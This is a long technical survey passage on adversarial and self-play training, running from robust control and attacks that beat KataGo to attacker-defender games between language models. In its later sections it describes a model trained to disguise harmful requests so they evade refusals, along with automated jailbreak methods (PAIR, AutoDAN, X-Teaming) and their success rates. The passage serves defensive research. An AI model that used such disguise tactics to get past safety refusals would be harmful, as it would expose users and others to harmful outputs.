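The controller chooses $u$ to keep $x$ near zero, and the adversary chooses $w$ to drive it away. If neither acts, $x$ grows 2.7-fold at every step. The controller's penalty and the adversary's reward at each step are both $x^2+u^2-2.0736\,w^2$. The last term penalizes the adversary for larger values of $|w|$.

Each policy consists of one number, with $u=-Kx$ and $w=-Lx$. Every step then multiplies $x$ by $m = 2.7+0.45K+0.15L$, and the system is stable if $m$ lies between −1 and 1. Adding up the costs from a starting state $x_0$ gives

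$$C(K,L) = x_0^2\;\frac{1+K^2-2.0736\,L^2}{1-m^2}.$$

At the equilibrium, $K$ is about −5.50, $L$ is about 0.88 and $m$ is about 0.36.

Suppose training starts with $K=-4.6$ and no adversary. Then $m$ is 0.63, so the system is stable. The adversary now trains against this fixed controller and raises $L$. When $L$ reaches about 2.47, $m$ reaches 1 while the numerator is still about 9.5, so the cost grows without limit as $m$ approaches 1. By following its gradient, the adversary makes the system unstable.

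Starting with a more robust controller doesn't always prevent this. With $K=-6.6$, the adversary has a finite best reply, $L\approx-2.56$, and the system stays stable. But when the controller trains against that fixed adversary, the numerator becomes $K^2-12.6$. As $K$ rises towards −2.9, $m$ again approaches 1, but the numerator is now negative, so the controller's cost falls without limit. The fixed adversary pushes harder as $x$ grows, and in a zero-sum game the penalty for its effort counts as the controller's gain, so the controller does better by letting $x$ grow.

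Zhang and colleagues prove that training converges to the equilibrium under a different schedule, in which the program fully trains the adversary before each small step of the controller. Training starts from a controller that even the worst-case adversary can't destabilise, and every later controller keeps this property. In their simulations, simpler schedules also usually worked from such a start, including one that updated both players at once. The proof covers only linear systems, so it doesn't apply directly to walking robots.

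The starting controller also seems to matter in more complicated systems. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) notes that RARL's adversary can learn faster than the protagonist, which leads to overly aggressive disturbances and unstable training. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* notes that a powerful adversary is easier to learn than a stable controller when the system is hard to stabilise, and that an adversary that is too strong can reduce robustness.

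### Beating a superhuman Go program

Go should be a favourable case for training against an adversary, because a program that learns by self-play always faces an opponent that is trying to beat it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program of its time, learned this way. It searches ahead before each move. Researchers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines. With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

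Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained adversaries against a frozen copy of KataGo. Their method changes ordinary self-play in four ways:

1. The adversary plays only against the frozen copy and learns only from its own moves.
2. When the adversary searches ahead, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. This requires running the network on chosen positions, but not seeing its parameters.
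3. The adversary starts from random parameters, which encourages it to look for weaknesses instead of becoming another strong Go player.
4. It first plays early, weak versions of KataGo. Once it wins often enough, it moves on to later versions and then to versions that search more.

The first adversary was trained with 0.13 percent of the computing used to train KataGo, and it beat KataGo in 99.9 percent of games when KataGo didn't search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game when the scoring rules favoured the adversary. After the researchers stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

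Repeating the attack against the patched program produced a different adversary. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The new adversary led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

Training this cyclic adversary took about 14 percent of the compute used to train KataGo. The adversary won all 1,048 games against the patched program playing without search, and 95.7 percent when the program used 4,096 visits per move. Against the unpatched program, it won 97 percent at 4,096 visits, 82 percent at a million and 72 percent at 10 million, although the last two figures come from only 50 games each. More search isn't a practical defence, because a single move at 10 million visits takes over an hour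 on high-end consumer hardware.

The adversary doesn't play Go well, and human amateurs can beat it. But one of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned its strategy from its games and won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. The adversary also won 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs that it had never trained against.

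### Three defences

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 percent of KataGo's self-play games from positions with the cyclic attack under way. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new version, and the adversary won 47 percent of games against it at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

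Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. In the second, the defender and the adversary took turns training for nine rounds. In each round, the defender played 18 percent of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, and then the adversary trained against the improved defender. The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. A convolutional network builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, while a vision transformer can relate distant points directly.

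The table shows how well new adversaries did. The last column compares the compute used to train each adversary with that used to train its opponent.

| Defence | Attack | Defender's visits | Adversary's wins | Relative compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | gift of two stones | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
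| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | cyclic, last adversary in the series | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | cyclic, last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | cyclic, separate adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The gift attack in the first row was new. KataGo needlessly gave up two stones and then couldn't recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network received a list of the moves the rule forbade.

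The nine-round defender lost only a few percent of its games against adversaries it had already faced, as long as it searched a little. But it had become a weaker Go player, and the undefended KataGo beat it in 66 percent of games when both used 4,096 visits. The separate adversary in the table found a new form of the cyclic attack even without access to the intermediate defenders.

Attacking the transformer seems to take a lot of computation mainly because the transformer had relatively little training and the adversary started from the original cyclic adversary. The adversary's extra training took about 410 days on one graphics processor (GPU), compared with 563 for the transformer. Even without this training, the original adversary won 2.5 percent of games against the transformer at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues also cite ResTNet, a hybrid of convolutional and transformer networks,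 which was more robust than a similar convolutional network but still vulnerable to some cyclic positions.

### Why self-play left the weakness

In theory, idealised forms of self-play converge to an equilibrium that no opponent can exploit. In practice, a program trains mostly on positions that arise when two copies of it play each other. If neither copy tries to build and capture a ring of stones, the program doesn't learn to judge one correctly.

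Tseng and colleagues suggest that playing an opponent of equal strength that chooses moves in the same way discourages exploration, so the program can settle on a method of judging whether a group is safe that fails for groups that form a ring. KataGo's developer had proposed that convolutional networks were at fault, but the transformer experiment is evidence against that. Self-play is a likely cause because the vulnerable programs share it, though the experiments don't rule out a general weakness of neural networks.

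A lack of examples can't be the whole explanation, because the nine-round defender trained against a great many cyclic attacks and still lost to new versions. For a human, the versions hardly differ. In the main cyclic attacks, an amateur would capture the small group inside the ring before the ring was in danger. The networks learned to handle the particular rings they trained against without learning this general defense.

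### When an adversary stops winning

Let $W(a,v)$ be the rate at which adversary $a$ beats defender $v$. Experiments can measure this only for adversaries that somebody has trained, but robustness depends on the best adversary that could exist. The measured rate is therefore only a lower bound:

$$W(a,v) \;\le\; \max_{a'} W(a',v).$$

The left side can be close to zero while the right side is close to one. An adversary that has stopped winning can no longer find winning plays from its own starting point with its own training method, but such plays may still exist.

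Against the nine-round defender at 4,096 visits, for example, the separate adversary stopped improving at a win rate of only 4 percent, while the last adversary in the series won 59 percent of its games. Someone who had trained only the separate adversary would have thought the defender nearly safe.

Something similar happened earlier in the series. The adversaries in rounds five, six and eight did poorly against their defenders, but the final adversary beat those defenders too. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier adversaries had got stuck, much as Alice did in the G-shaped maze. When a language model trains against an attacker until the attacks stop working, the attacker may likewise have got stuck, and the model may still be vulnerable to other attacks.

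### Several adversaries at once

One response is to train against several adversaries. Vinitsky and colleagues illustrate the reason with a robot that walks east while an adversary controls the wind. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to lean north, and it may fall when the wind stops. Adding random noise to the wind doesn't help much, because the gusts cancel out on average. With several adversaries, one can send wind from the north and another from the south, so the robot has to learn a walk that copes with both.

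They checked for this kind of overfitting by pairing protagonists with adversaries from other training runs. Protagonists trained with one adversary did well against their own adversary but very badly against the others. Those trained with three generally did well against all the adversaries.

The researchers also tested the robots without adversaries, first over a grid of masses and frictions and then on eight new tasks that changed the friction of separate body parts. The table gives average rewards over ten training runs. The agents in the last row trained on random masses and frictions from the grid's ranges.

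| Training | Hopper, grid | Hopper, new | Half-cheetah, grid | Half-cheetah, new | Ant, grid | Ant, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 1,182 | 472 | 5,659 | 5,592 | 6,336 | 2,908 |
| One adversary | 1,094 | 913 | 5,593 | 5,664 | 6,349 | 3,206 |
| Three adversaries | 2,039 | 1,598 | 5,912 | 6,046 | 6,432 | 3,272 |
| Five adversaries | 2,021 | 1,565 | 6,323 | 6,406 | 6,438 | 3,203 |
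| Random mass and friction | 2,662 | 1,636 | 3,864 | 3,656 | 6,743 | 3,613 |

Training against three adversaries beat training against one in every column, but the gain was large only for the hopper and very small for the ant. Training with random masses and frictions worked even better for both of these robots. Random training failed on the half-cheetah because the agent concentrated on the lowest frictions at the expense of the rest. When the researchers chose a better range of frictions, random training did best there too. The main advantage of a population of adversaries is that the designer doesn't have to find a suitable range.

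More adversaries don't always help. On the new hopper tasks, results improved with up to three adversaries and then roughly declined, perhaps because each adversary got less practice. Vinitsky and colleagues say they don't have a good theoretical explanation for why populations work. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) reports that a group worked well when the program updated only the few adversaries that hurt the protagonist most. When it updated all of them, the protagonist did poorly even against the worst adversary in its own group.

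For Go, Tseng and colleagues suggest methods that maintain a population of strategies, but they didn't test any. They also call for attacks that need less computing, because attacking took 18 times as much computing as defending over their nine rounds.

### Testing with new adversaries

A population still contains only the adversaries that training produced, so many researchers now test the finished protagonist by freezing it and training a new adversary against it. Pinto and colleagues already ran this test in 2017, and RARL's policies did better than ordinary ones. *UACER* (2025) and *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) use it for newer versions of RARL.

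Testing a policy against a new adversary can reveal weaknesses that ordinary scores don't show. In *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a standard driving policy began with a high reward and no collisions, but its performance dropped rapidly as a new adversary learned to disturb its steering and acceleration. A policy that had already trained against an adversary in a non-zero-sum game still had no failures.

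But a new adversary can also get stuck before it finds a strong attack. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested six defended agents against 432 attackers, each trained with different settings. The strongest 5 percent of attackers, about 22 for each agent, overlapped little between agents. An attacker tuned against one defence may therefore make another look much safer than it is, so a fair test has to tune attackers separately for each defence.

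Testing against a finite set of attackers can't prove a defender safe, so Tseng and colleagues also measure how much computing an attacker needs. By this measure, the nine rounds did not help a defender that searched little. At 256 visits, the separate adversary was winning over 60 percent of games after 500 GPU-days, less computing than the original adversary needed to learn to exploit undefended KataGo. The defence did better at 4,096 visits. At that setting, the original adversary won 97 percent of games after 2,223 GPU-days, while the last adversary in the series won 59 percent after 7,337.

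## Attacker and defender language models

The rules of Go determine who won, but when two language models play against each other, the designer needs another way to tell whether one of them made a mistake. The designer also has to stop the predictor from winning by always giving the same answer, such as a refusal.

### A word game with an automatic winner

One early solution was to pick a game that a simple program can score. *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2024) used Adversarial Taboo, which other researchers had introduced in 2021. The attacker knows a secret word and, without saying it, tries to steer the conversation so that the defender says it by accident. The defender can guess the word at any time and wins if the guess is correct. The attacker wins if the guess is wrong or the defender says the word by accident. If nobody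 wins within five turns, the game is a tie.

The defender's reward is the negative of the attacker's, so the game is zero-sum. The attacker gains little by producing random nonsense, because even a defender that has learned nothing can decline to guess and tie.

The same model played both attacker and defender. The open models of the time couldn't follow the rules reliably, so Cheng and colleagues first trained them to imitate the winners of games that OpenAI's GPT-4 had played against itself. The models then went through three rounds of self-play, with secret words from a list of 50,000. They learned only from the winner's moves, because penalizing the loser's moves made training unstable. They also trained on ordinary instruction-following examples to preserve their general language ability.

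The table gives the geometric mean of each model's scores on eight benchmarks, mostly of reasoning.

| Training | LLaMA-2-7B | Baichuan-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.17 | 54.21 |
| Imitation of GPT-4's games | 50.22 | 55.45 |
| Imitation, then ordinary examples | 51.20 | 55.80 |
| Imitation, then self-play with ordinary examples | 52.58 | 56.75 |

Self-play therefore accounts for about 1.4 of LLaMA's 3.4 points and 1.0 of Baichuan's 2.5. When LLaMA trained on two guessing games without an opponent, it ended up slightly worse than it started. Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to the contest, but they note that one of the two games, which involves guessing cities, covers a much narrower range of topics.

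The models' win rate against GPT-4 rose with every round of self-play. GPT-4 was an outside opponent but a familiar one, since the models had begun by imitating it. The researchers didn't establish whether the models had also learned to bluff or cheat in other situations.

### Hiding a mistake in a correct solution

A process reward model checks each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. Developers usually train it on a fixed collection of correct and incorrect steps, so it may miss kinds of error that the collection lacks. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) have a generator write new errors during training. The generator rewrites a correct step from a worked solution so that it is wrong. The reward model, the predictor here, then judges the new step.

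| New step | Reward model's verdict | Generator's reward | Reward model's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | correct | 1 | −1 |
| wrong | wrong | 0 | 1 |
| still correct | correct | −1 | 1 |
| still correct | wrong | −1 | −1 |

The game isn't zero-sum, because the rewards don't always add up to the same number. But when the new step is wrong, the reward model's reward is 1 minus twice the generator's, so the two are direct opponents.

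The generator gets −1 for a correct step and 0 for a wrong step that the reward model catches, so it always does better with a wrong step. If the reward model saw only the generator's steps, it could therefore win by labeling every step wrong. Juneja and colleagues prevent this by drawing half of the reward model's training examples from the original correct steps. The other half come from current and past versions of the generator, so that the reward model can still catch older errors.

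The game also needs a reliable way to tell whether the new step is wrong. Suppose the generator only rewords a correct step and the reward model accepts it. Counting this as a successful deception would train the reward model to reject correct mathematics.

Juneja and colleagues compare each new step with the original using a program that doesn't use a language model. The program first checks that the two steps are close but not identical. For example, the new step must be between half and twice the length of the original, and an edit-distance score, which runs from 0 to 1, can't exceed 0.35. The program then looks for errors, such as algebra that isn't equivalent, different numerical results, division by zero or inconsistent units. The method requires a worked solution to every training problem, but nobody has to label individual steps.

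The generator's errors became subtler during training. In one problem, a die has the faces 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. If the first roll is odd, all the odd numbers double, and if it is even, all the even numbers halve. The task is to find the probability that the next roll is a 2. After 500 training steps, the generator miscounted the odd faces. After 3,000, it correctly gave the probability as 1/3 following an odd roll and 1/6 following an even one, but then took the plain average of the two, 1/4. The right answer is 2/9, because the first roll is twice as likely to be even as odd.

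### What the convergence theorem requires

Juneja and colleagues prove that their game has an equilibrium, and claim that training converges to it quickly. Both players maximize a modified reward:

$$U'_i = U_i - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_i\,\|\,\pi_i^{0}) + c_H H(\pi_i).$$

Here $U_i$ is player $i$'s expected reward. The second term penalizes the player for moving away from its starting policy $\pi_i^0$, and the third rewards entropy, so that the player keeps varying its output. The players also use a different update rule, optimistic gradient descent-ascent:

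$$z_{t+1} = z_t - \eta\,\big(2F(z_t) - F(z_{t-1})\big),$$

where $z$ contains both players' parameters, $\eta$ is the step size, and $F$ contains the gradients of their losses. Using the previous gradient as well as the current one partly anticipates the opponent's next move. In the $xy$ game, where ordinary simultaneous steps spiral outward, 1,000 optimistic steps of 0.1 take the players from a distance of 1 to about 0.006.

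The existence proof needs only a finite set of possible outputs and rewards that change continuously with the players' probabilities. The convergence theorem relies on the much stronger assumption that $F$ is strongly monotone, which roughly means that following the gradients brings any two joint strategies closer together. Juneja and colleagues infer strong monotonicity from the fact that each player's modified reward has a single peak when the opponent's strategy is fixed.

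That inference isn't valid in general. Balduzzi and colleagues give a counterexample, a game in which both players gain from $w_1w_2$. When the players' interaction doesn't cancel out, the penalties have to be strong enough to outweigh it, and here their weight was only 0.01. The argument also concerns probabilities of outputs, whereas training changes network parameters. Juneja and colleagues say they don't claim to find the equilibrium.

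Even so, both changes helped in practice. With one solver, accuracy on MATH problems was 91.0 percent with the full method, 86.4 percent without the entropy reward, 84.6 percent without the optimistic rule and 83.6 percent without either.

### Errors the generator didn't write

The researchers tested the reward model by using it to guide other language models, the solvers, through mathematics problems. Each solver proposed up to five versions of a step. The errors came from the solvers, so this tests the reward model on mistakes that were not generated in the game. The other reward models in the table were trained on a fixed set of labelled steps and on steps labelled automatically by a tree-search method, ReST-MCTS. The figures are accuracies in percent, averaged over four solvers from the paper's individual results.

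| Benchmark | Fixed labelled steps | ReST-MCTS | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 80.6 | 89.3 | 88.5 |
| JEEBench | 53.9 | 64.6 | 67.7 |
| OlympiadBench | 62.4 | 73.4 | 78.6 |
| AIME25 | 74.0 | 83.9 | 86.4 |
| AMC | 39.0 | 53.7 | 55.3 |
| Average | 62.0 | 73.0 | 75.3 |

The paper reports an average gain of 3.4 points over ReST-MCTS, but averaging its individual results gives a gain of 2.3. At least one of its printed averages is wrong, because it lists 72.6 for a row whose mean is 79.9.

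Adversarial training brought no gain on MATH500, which resembles the training problems, but helped on all the other benchmarks. One would expect this if the generator had exposed the reward model to a wider range of errors. On university science problems, the gain over ReST-MCTS was smaller, at 1.2 to 1.7 points. With the smallest solver, a search method that needs no trained reward model did better than both adversarial training and ReST-MCTS.

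Training a solver to earn high scores from the reward model is a harder test, since the solver may find ways to exploit the model. Gemma-3-12B reached 86.8 percent on MATH500 when trained with the adversarial reward model, compared with 83.0 percent with ReST-MCTS and 80.0 percent with a reward for the final answer alone.

But the reward model repeatedly accepted solutions that used a theorem when its conditions didn't hold. In one case, the solver applied a test for alternating series to a series that didn't alternate. Juneja and colleagues suspect that the generator had trouble writing errors of this kind. If so, the generator's limits restrict which errors the reward model learns to catch, just as Alice's limits hold Bob back in asymmetric self-play.

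### True and false claims about a picture

*DUEL* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) removes the outside check. Its generator, the challenger, writes a true claim about an unlabelled picture, then changes the claim slightly to make it false. The solver judges separately whether each claim is true. The challenger and the solver start as copies of the same vision-language model, which takes pictures and text as input.

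The challenger earns the negative of the solver's reward, plus a bonus for a small change:

$$0.2\,e^{-5d}, \qquad d = \frac{\text{number of edits}}{\text{length of the longer claim}}.$$

Suppose the true claim is "sales in 2015 were higher than in 2014", and the challenger replaces "higher" with "lower". If each word counts as one unit, $d$ is 1/8 and the bonus is about 0.11. If the challenger replaces the whole sentence, $d$ is close to 1 and the bonus is about 0.001, so the formula in effect penalizes large changes.

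Without this penalty, the challenger might write a false claim so implausible that the solver could reject it without looking at the picture, such as "sales in 2015 were negative". When the two claims have nearly the same wording, the solver has to use the picture to tell them apart.

The program always counts the first claim as true and the second as false, without checking either. If the challenger misreads a chart and the solver reads it correctly, the program penalizes the solver and rewards the challenger. A small edit meant to make a claim false can also leave it true. The mathematics game prevents this problem by comparing against a worked solution.

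Training raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average score on eight visual reasoning benchmarks from 64.6 to 66.0, while the best rival methods reached 65.5. Three other models gained between 1.1 and 1.8 points. When Qiu and colleagues removed the bonus for small changes, Qwen's average was 65.1. When the challenger wrote the false claim without seeing the true one, the average was 64.6, the same as without training. Closely pairing the false claim with the true one therefore seems essential to the gain. But the benchmarks contain ordinary questions, not deliberate deceptions, so the results don't show how the solver would handle false claims from another adversary.

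The solver's reward also depends on how probable its response was:

$$R_S = \pm\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi(w_t\mid \text{picture},\text{claim},w_{<t})\Big),$$

with a plus sign for a correct verdict and a minus sign for a wrong one. Here $w_t$ is the $t$-th of the response's $T$ tokens. The paper says this favours confident correct answers and penalizes confident errors, but the formula does the opposite. If every token has a probability of 0.9, the reward is 0.11 for a correct verdict and −0.11 for a wrong one. If every token has a probability of 0.5, the rewards are 0.69 and −0.69. An appendix acknowledges that less confident correct answers earn more, and defends this as a way to emphasize hard examples. Replacing the formula with a plain reward for correctness lowered the average only to 65.4.

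In long runs, the solver increasingly answered "no" to everything. Its reward on true claims fell to zero after about 3,000 steps, and it stopped learning to accept them. A guaranteed minimum reward for correct verdicts prevented this. The main results came from runs of 5,000 steps without that minimum. Qiu and colleagues say they stopped these runs before the full collapse affected benchmark scores.

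### Training one model to attack and defend

A safety-trained language model should refuse harmful requests, but attackers can often disguise them. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) train a single model to act as both an attacker, which writes such prompts, and a defender, which responds to them. The attacker's task is to rewrite a harmful request so that it looks innocent, or a harmless one so that it looks suspicious, without changing what it really asks for. Each side can reason privately before it writes.

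A separate classifier decides whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the defender refused. The defender gains one reward for a harmless response and another for refusing only when it should, and loses them otherwise. The attacker receives the opposite amounts. Smaller rewards that aren't zero-sum encourage both models to use the right format and the attacker to preserve the original intent.

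The harmless prompts keep the defender from winning by refusing everything. Suppose both main rewards have size 1. The defender earns 2 for refusing a harmful prompt or safely answering a harmless one. If it refuses a harmless prompt, it gains 1 for safety and loses 1 for the refusal, so it earns 0. On an equal mix of prompts, a defender that always refuses averages 1, while one that refuses only the harmful ones and safely answers the rest averages 2.

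Liu and colleagues also prove that, at equilibrium, the defender gives a safe response to every prompt. In the proof, an unsafe response scores −1 and a safe one scores at least 0:

1. Suppose some prompt gets an unsafe response. An attacker that always sent this prompt would hold the defender to −1, so the equilibrium attacker must hold it to −1 or less.
2. A defender that refused everything would score at least 0 against the same attacker. The original defender could therefore do better by switching, so the two weren't at equilibrium.

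The theorem doesn't establish that training reaches an equilibrium, as Liu and colleagues point out, and "safe" means only that the classifier labels a response safe. The proof also assumes that the model gives a fixed response to each prompt. Language models usually sample their responses, and in that case the argument shows only that the average reward isn't negative, so an occasional unsafe response is still possible.

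Applying the theorem to the actual training game raises a further problem. An appendix treats the extra rewards as limits on the strategies each player may use, and excludes defenders that refuse harmless requests. But the second step of the proof relies on such a defender. Repairing the proof would require assuming that some permitted defender is safe on every prompt.

### Attacks on a fixed defender become repetitive

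For comparison, Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a defender that didn't change. The attacker kept winning, but used a single tactic in 86.3 percent of its attacks, a clear case of generator collapse. In self-play, no tactic made up more than 30 percent of attacks. By a measure that discounts rare tactics, the attacker used the equivalent of 4.6 tactics in self-play, compared with 1.9 against the fixed defender. In self-play, a successful tactic stops working once the defender learns to resist it, so the attacker has to find others.

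The next table shows how self-play changed the defender in two of the five models, both of which already had ordinary safety training. The first two rows give the share of disguised harmful prompts that got a harmful response, and the next two give the share of harmless prompts that the model answered. The last row gives the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instruction-following.

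| Test | Qwen2.5-14B, before | After | Llama-3.1-8B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses, WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 37.2% | 67.5% | 21.4% |
| Harmful responses, HarmBench | 13.1% | 6.4% | 25.9% | 14.4% |
| Harmless prompts answered, WildJailbreak | 99.2% | 96.9% | 98.4% | 93.6% |
| Harmless prompts answered, XSTest | 95.6% | 96.3% | 92.4% | 94.9% |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 36.9% | 38.1% | 24.7% | 21.4% |

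The increase in refusals was small. By contrast, a competing method that made Llama almost completely resistant to harmful prompts left it answering only 0.4 percent of the harmless prompts in XSTest.

The models in the table trained on ordinary conversations alongside the game. Without those conversations, Qwen's AlpacaEval score fell to 21.0 percent, although Qwen gave harmful responses to only 27.2 percent of the WildJailbreak prompts. The game probably didn't cause the loss of general ability, because the score was about as low, at 22.5 percent, when only the defender trained, and higher, at 37.7 percent, when both sides played without private reasoning.

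Training against a changing attacker improved safety more than training on fixed prompts. When both training runs included ordinary conversations, Qwen gave harmful responses to 50.5 percent of the WildJailbreak prompts after training on fixed prompts and 37.2 percent after self-play. On DAN, another set of disguised prompts, the rates were about equal, at 10.4 and 10.6 percent. The requests that the attacker rewrote also came from WildJailbreak, so that test isn't entirely independent of the training.

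### Attacks from outside the game

Liu and colleagues also tested the defenders against three automated attack methods not used in training. PAIR repeatedly revises a prompt, AutoDAN searches for an effective one by optimization, and X-Teaming plans an attack over a whole conversation. The table gives each method's success rate before and after self-play.

| Model | PAIR | AutoDAN | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
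| Qwen2.5-3B | 29.7% → 14.8% | 51.8% → 45.2% | 88% → 62% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.5% → 18.5% | 55.5% → 33.6% | 88% → 80% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 21.8% → 10.8% | 17.0% → 10.5% | 76% → 66% |

Every success rate fell, so the defenders had learned to resist more than their own attacker. These tests used different classifiers from the one used in training, so the defenders probably hadn't just learned to score well on that one. But X-Teaming still succeeded in most of its attempts. One likely reason is that the training game ends after a single prompt and response, so the defender never trains against attacks that build up over several turns.

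These methods adapt their prompts to the defender, but they don't train a new attacker against it, which is how researchers beat the defended Go programs. The measured success rates are therefore only lower bounds on how often an attacker could succeed, as in Go.

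## Language models that write their own problems

The language-model games above still depend on human material, such as worked solutions or harmful requests. In 2025, researchers began training models on problems that the models wrote themselves. The generator, usually called the proposer or challenger, writes the problems, and the predictor, called the solver, tries to answer them. Since a proposer, unlike Alice, can write a problem that it can't solve, the right answer has to come from elsewhere, such as from running code or from the solver's most common answer.

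### Absolute Zero: Python supplies the answer

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains a single language model as both proposer and solver. Every problem concerns a short Python program $p$, an input $i$ and the output $o=p(i)$, and the solver must work out one of the three from the other two. For example, if $p$ squares a number and adds 1, the solver might be given $p$ and the input 3 and have to work out the output, 10.

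- In a deduction problem, the solver sees the program and the input 3, and has to predict 10.
- In an abduction problem, it sees the program and the output 10, and has to find an input. Python runs the program on the solver's answer, so −3 is as good as 3.
- In an induction problem, it sees a few inputs with their outputs and a short description, and has to write the program. Python tests the result on inputs that the solver hasn't seen, so a program that only lists the examples fails.

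The researchers supply one example, a program that returns its input unchanged. The model writes a first stock of problems from it, and training then repeats these steps:

1. The model sees a few of its earlier problems and writes a different program with an input. For induction, it takes an earlier program and writes new inputs and a description.
2. Python runs each program and discards any that crash, use forbidden packages or give different outputs on two runs. The output of a valid program completes the problem.
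3. The model attempts each new problem several times, and its success rate determines the proposer's reward.
4. The model solves a batch of each kind of problem and earns 1 for each correct answer.
5. A single reinforcement-learning update trains the model on both roles. It compares each reward with the average for the same role and kind of problem, so that an easy kind doesn't make a hard one look like a failure.

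This reward is grounded because Python computes the answer independently of the model. Running each program twice also excludes most programs with random outputs, which, like coin flips, the model could not learn to predict.

### R-Zero: the solver votes on the answer

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, start with two copies of a model, a challenger and a solver, and train them separately on mathematics questions. Nothing outside the models checks the answers. A round has three stages:

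1. The challenger writes questions, and the frozen solver answers each one 10 times. The most common answer becomes the question's label. The challenger earns the most when half of the answers match the label, and it loses reward for questions worded like others in the same batch. If half the batch consists of near-copies, each copy loses 0.5.
2. The program freezes the challenger and has it write 8,000 questions. It keeps a question only if between 3 and 7 of the solver's 10 answers match the label.
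3. The solver trains on these questions, earning 1 whenever its answer matches the label.

The last stage uses a self-consistency reward, which works well if the solver's most common answer is usually right. But suppose the solver answers a problem 10 times, giving 12 five times, 15 twice, and three other answers once each. If the right answer is 15, the challenger still gets its highest reward, and the solver trains towards 12.

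The filter is useful even when the label is right, because R-Zero's training algorithm, GRPO, compares each answer's reward with the average for the same question. If every answer to a question gets the same reward, GRPO learns nothing from it.

### What the two proposers earn

Let $\bar r$ be the solver's success rate according to Python, and $p$ the share of its answers that match the most common one. The proposers' main rewards are

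$$r_{\text{AZ}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1,\\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases} \qquad r_{\text{R-Zero}} = 1-2\left|p-\tfrac12\right|.$$

The table compares them for 8 attempts. The last column gives the reward in a strictly opposed game, which is always 1 minus the success rate.

| Successes out of 8 | Absolute Zero | R-Zero | Strictly opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
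| 0 | 0 | cannot occur | 1 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In R-Zero, a success only means that an answer matches the most common one. At least one answer always does, so $p$ can't be 0. One success out of eight means that all eight answers are different.

Absolute Zero's formula appears to favour problems that the solver almost never gets right, but luck changes this. If the solver has a chance $q$ of success on each attempt, the proposer's expected reward over 8 attempts is

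$$(1-q) - (1-q)^8.$$

The second term is the chance that every attempt fails, in which case the proposer earns nothing. The expected reward is highest when the solver gets a problem right about a quarter of the time ($q \approx 0.26$), and it is only 0.07 when $q$ is 0.01. R-Zero's reward peaks at one half, as the learnability score does.

Neither game is zero-sum. In Absolute Zero, if we ignore penalties for wrong answers and bad formatting, the proposer's reward and the solver's average reward add up to 1 unless the solver always fails, in which case both are 0. The same model also plays both roles and trains to increase both rewards. In R-Zero, the challenger and the solver are opponents only when $p$ is above one half. Below that, both earn more as $p$ rises.

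A strictly zero-sum proposer would write problems that nobody can solve. In Absolute Zero, it could write a program that multiplies two whole numbers greater than 1, run it on two very long primes, and ask for the inputs. Python does the multiplication instantly, but the solver would have to factor the product. In R-Zero, the challenger could leave out a number that the question needs. If the solver's ten answers all differed, a strictly zero-sum challenger would get a reward of 0.9. R-Zero's formula gives it 0.2, and the filter then removes the question.

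### How much Absolute Zero improved its models

Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on three sets of human-written coding problems and six of mathematics problems. The overall score is the mean of the coding and mathematics averages.

| Starting model | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 16.0 → 19.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 40.7 |
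| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 40.2 → 50.4 |
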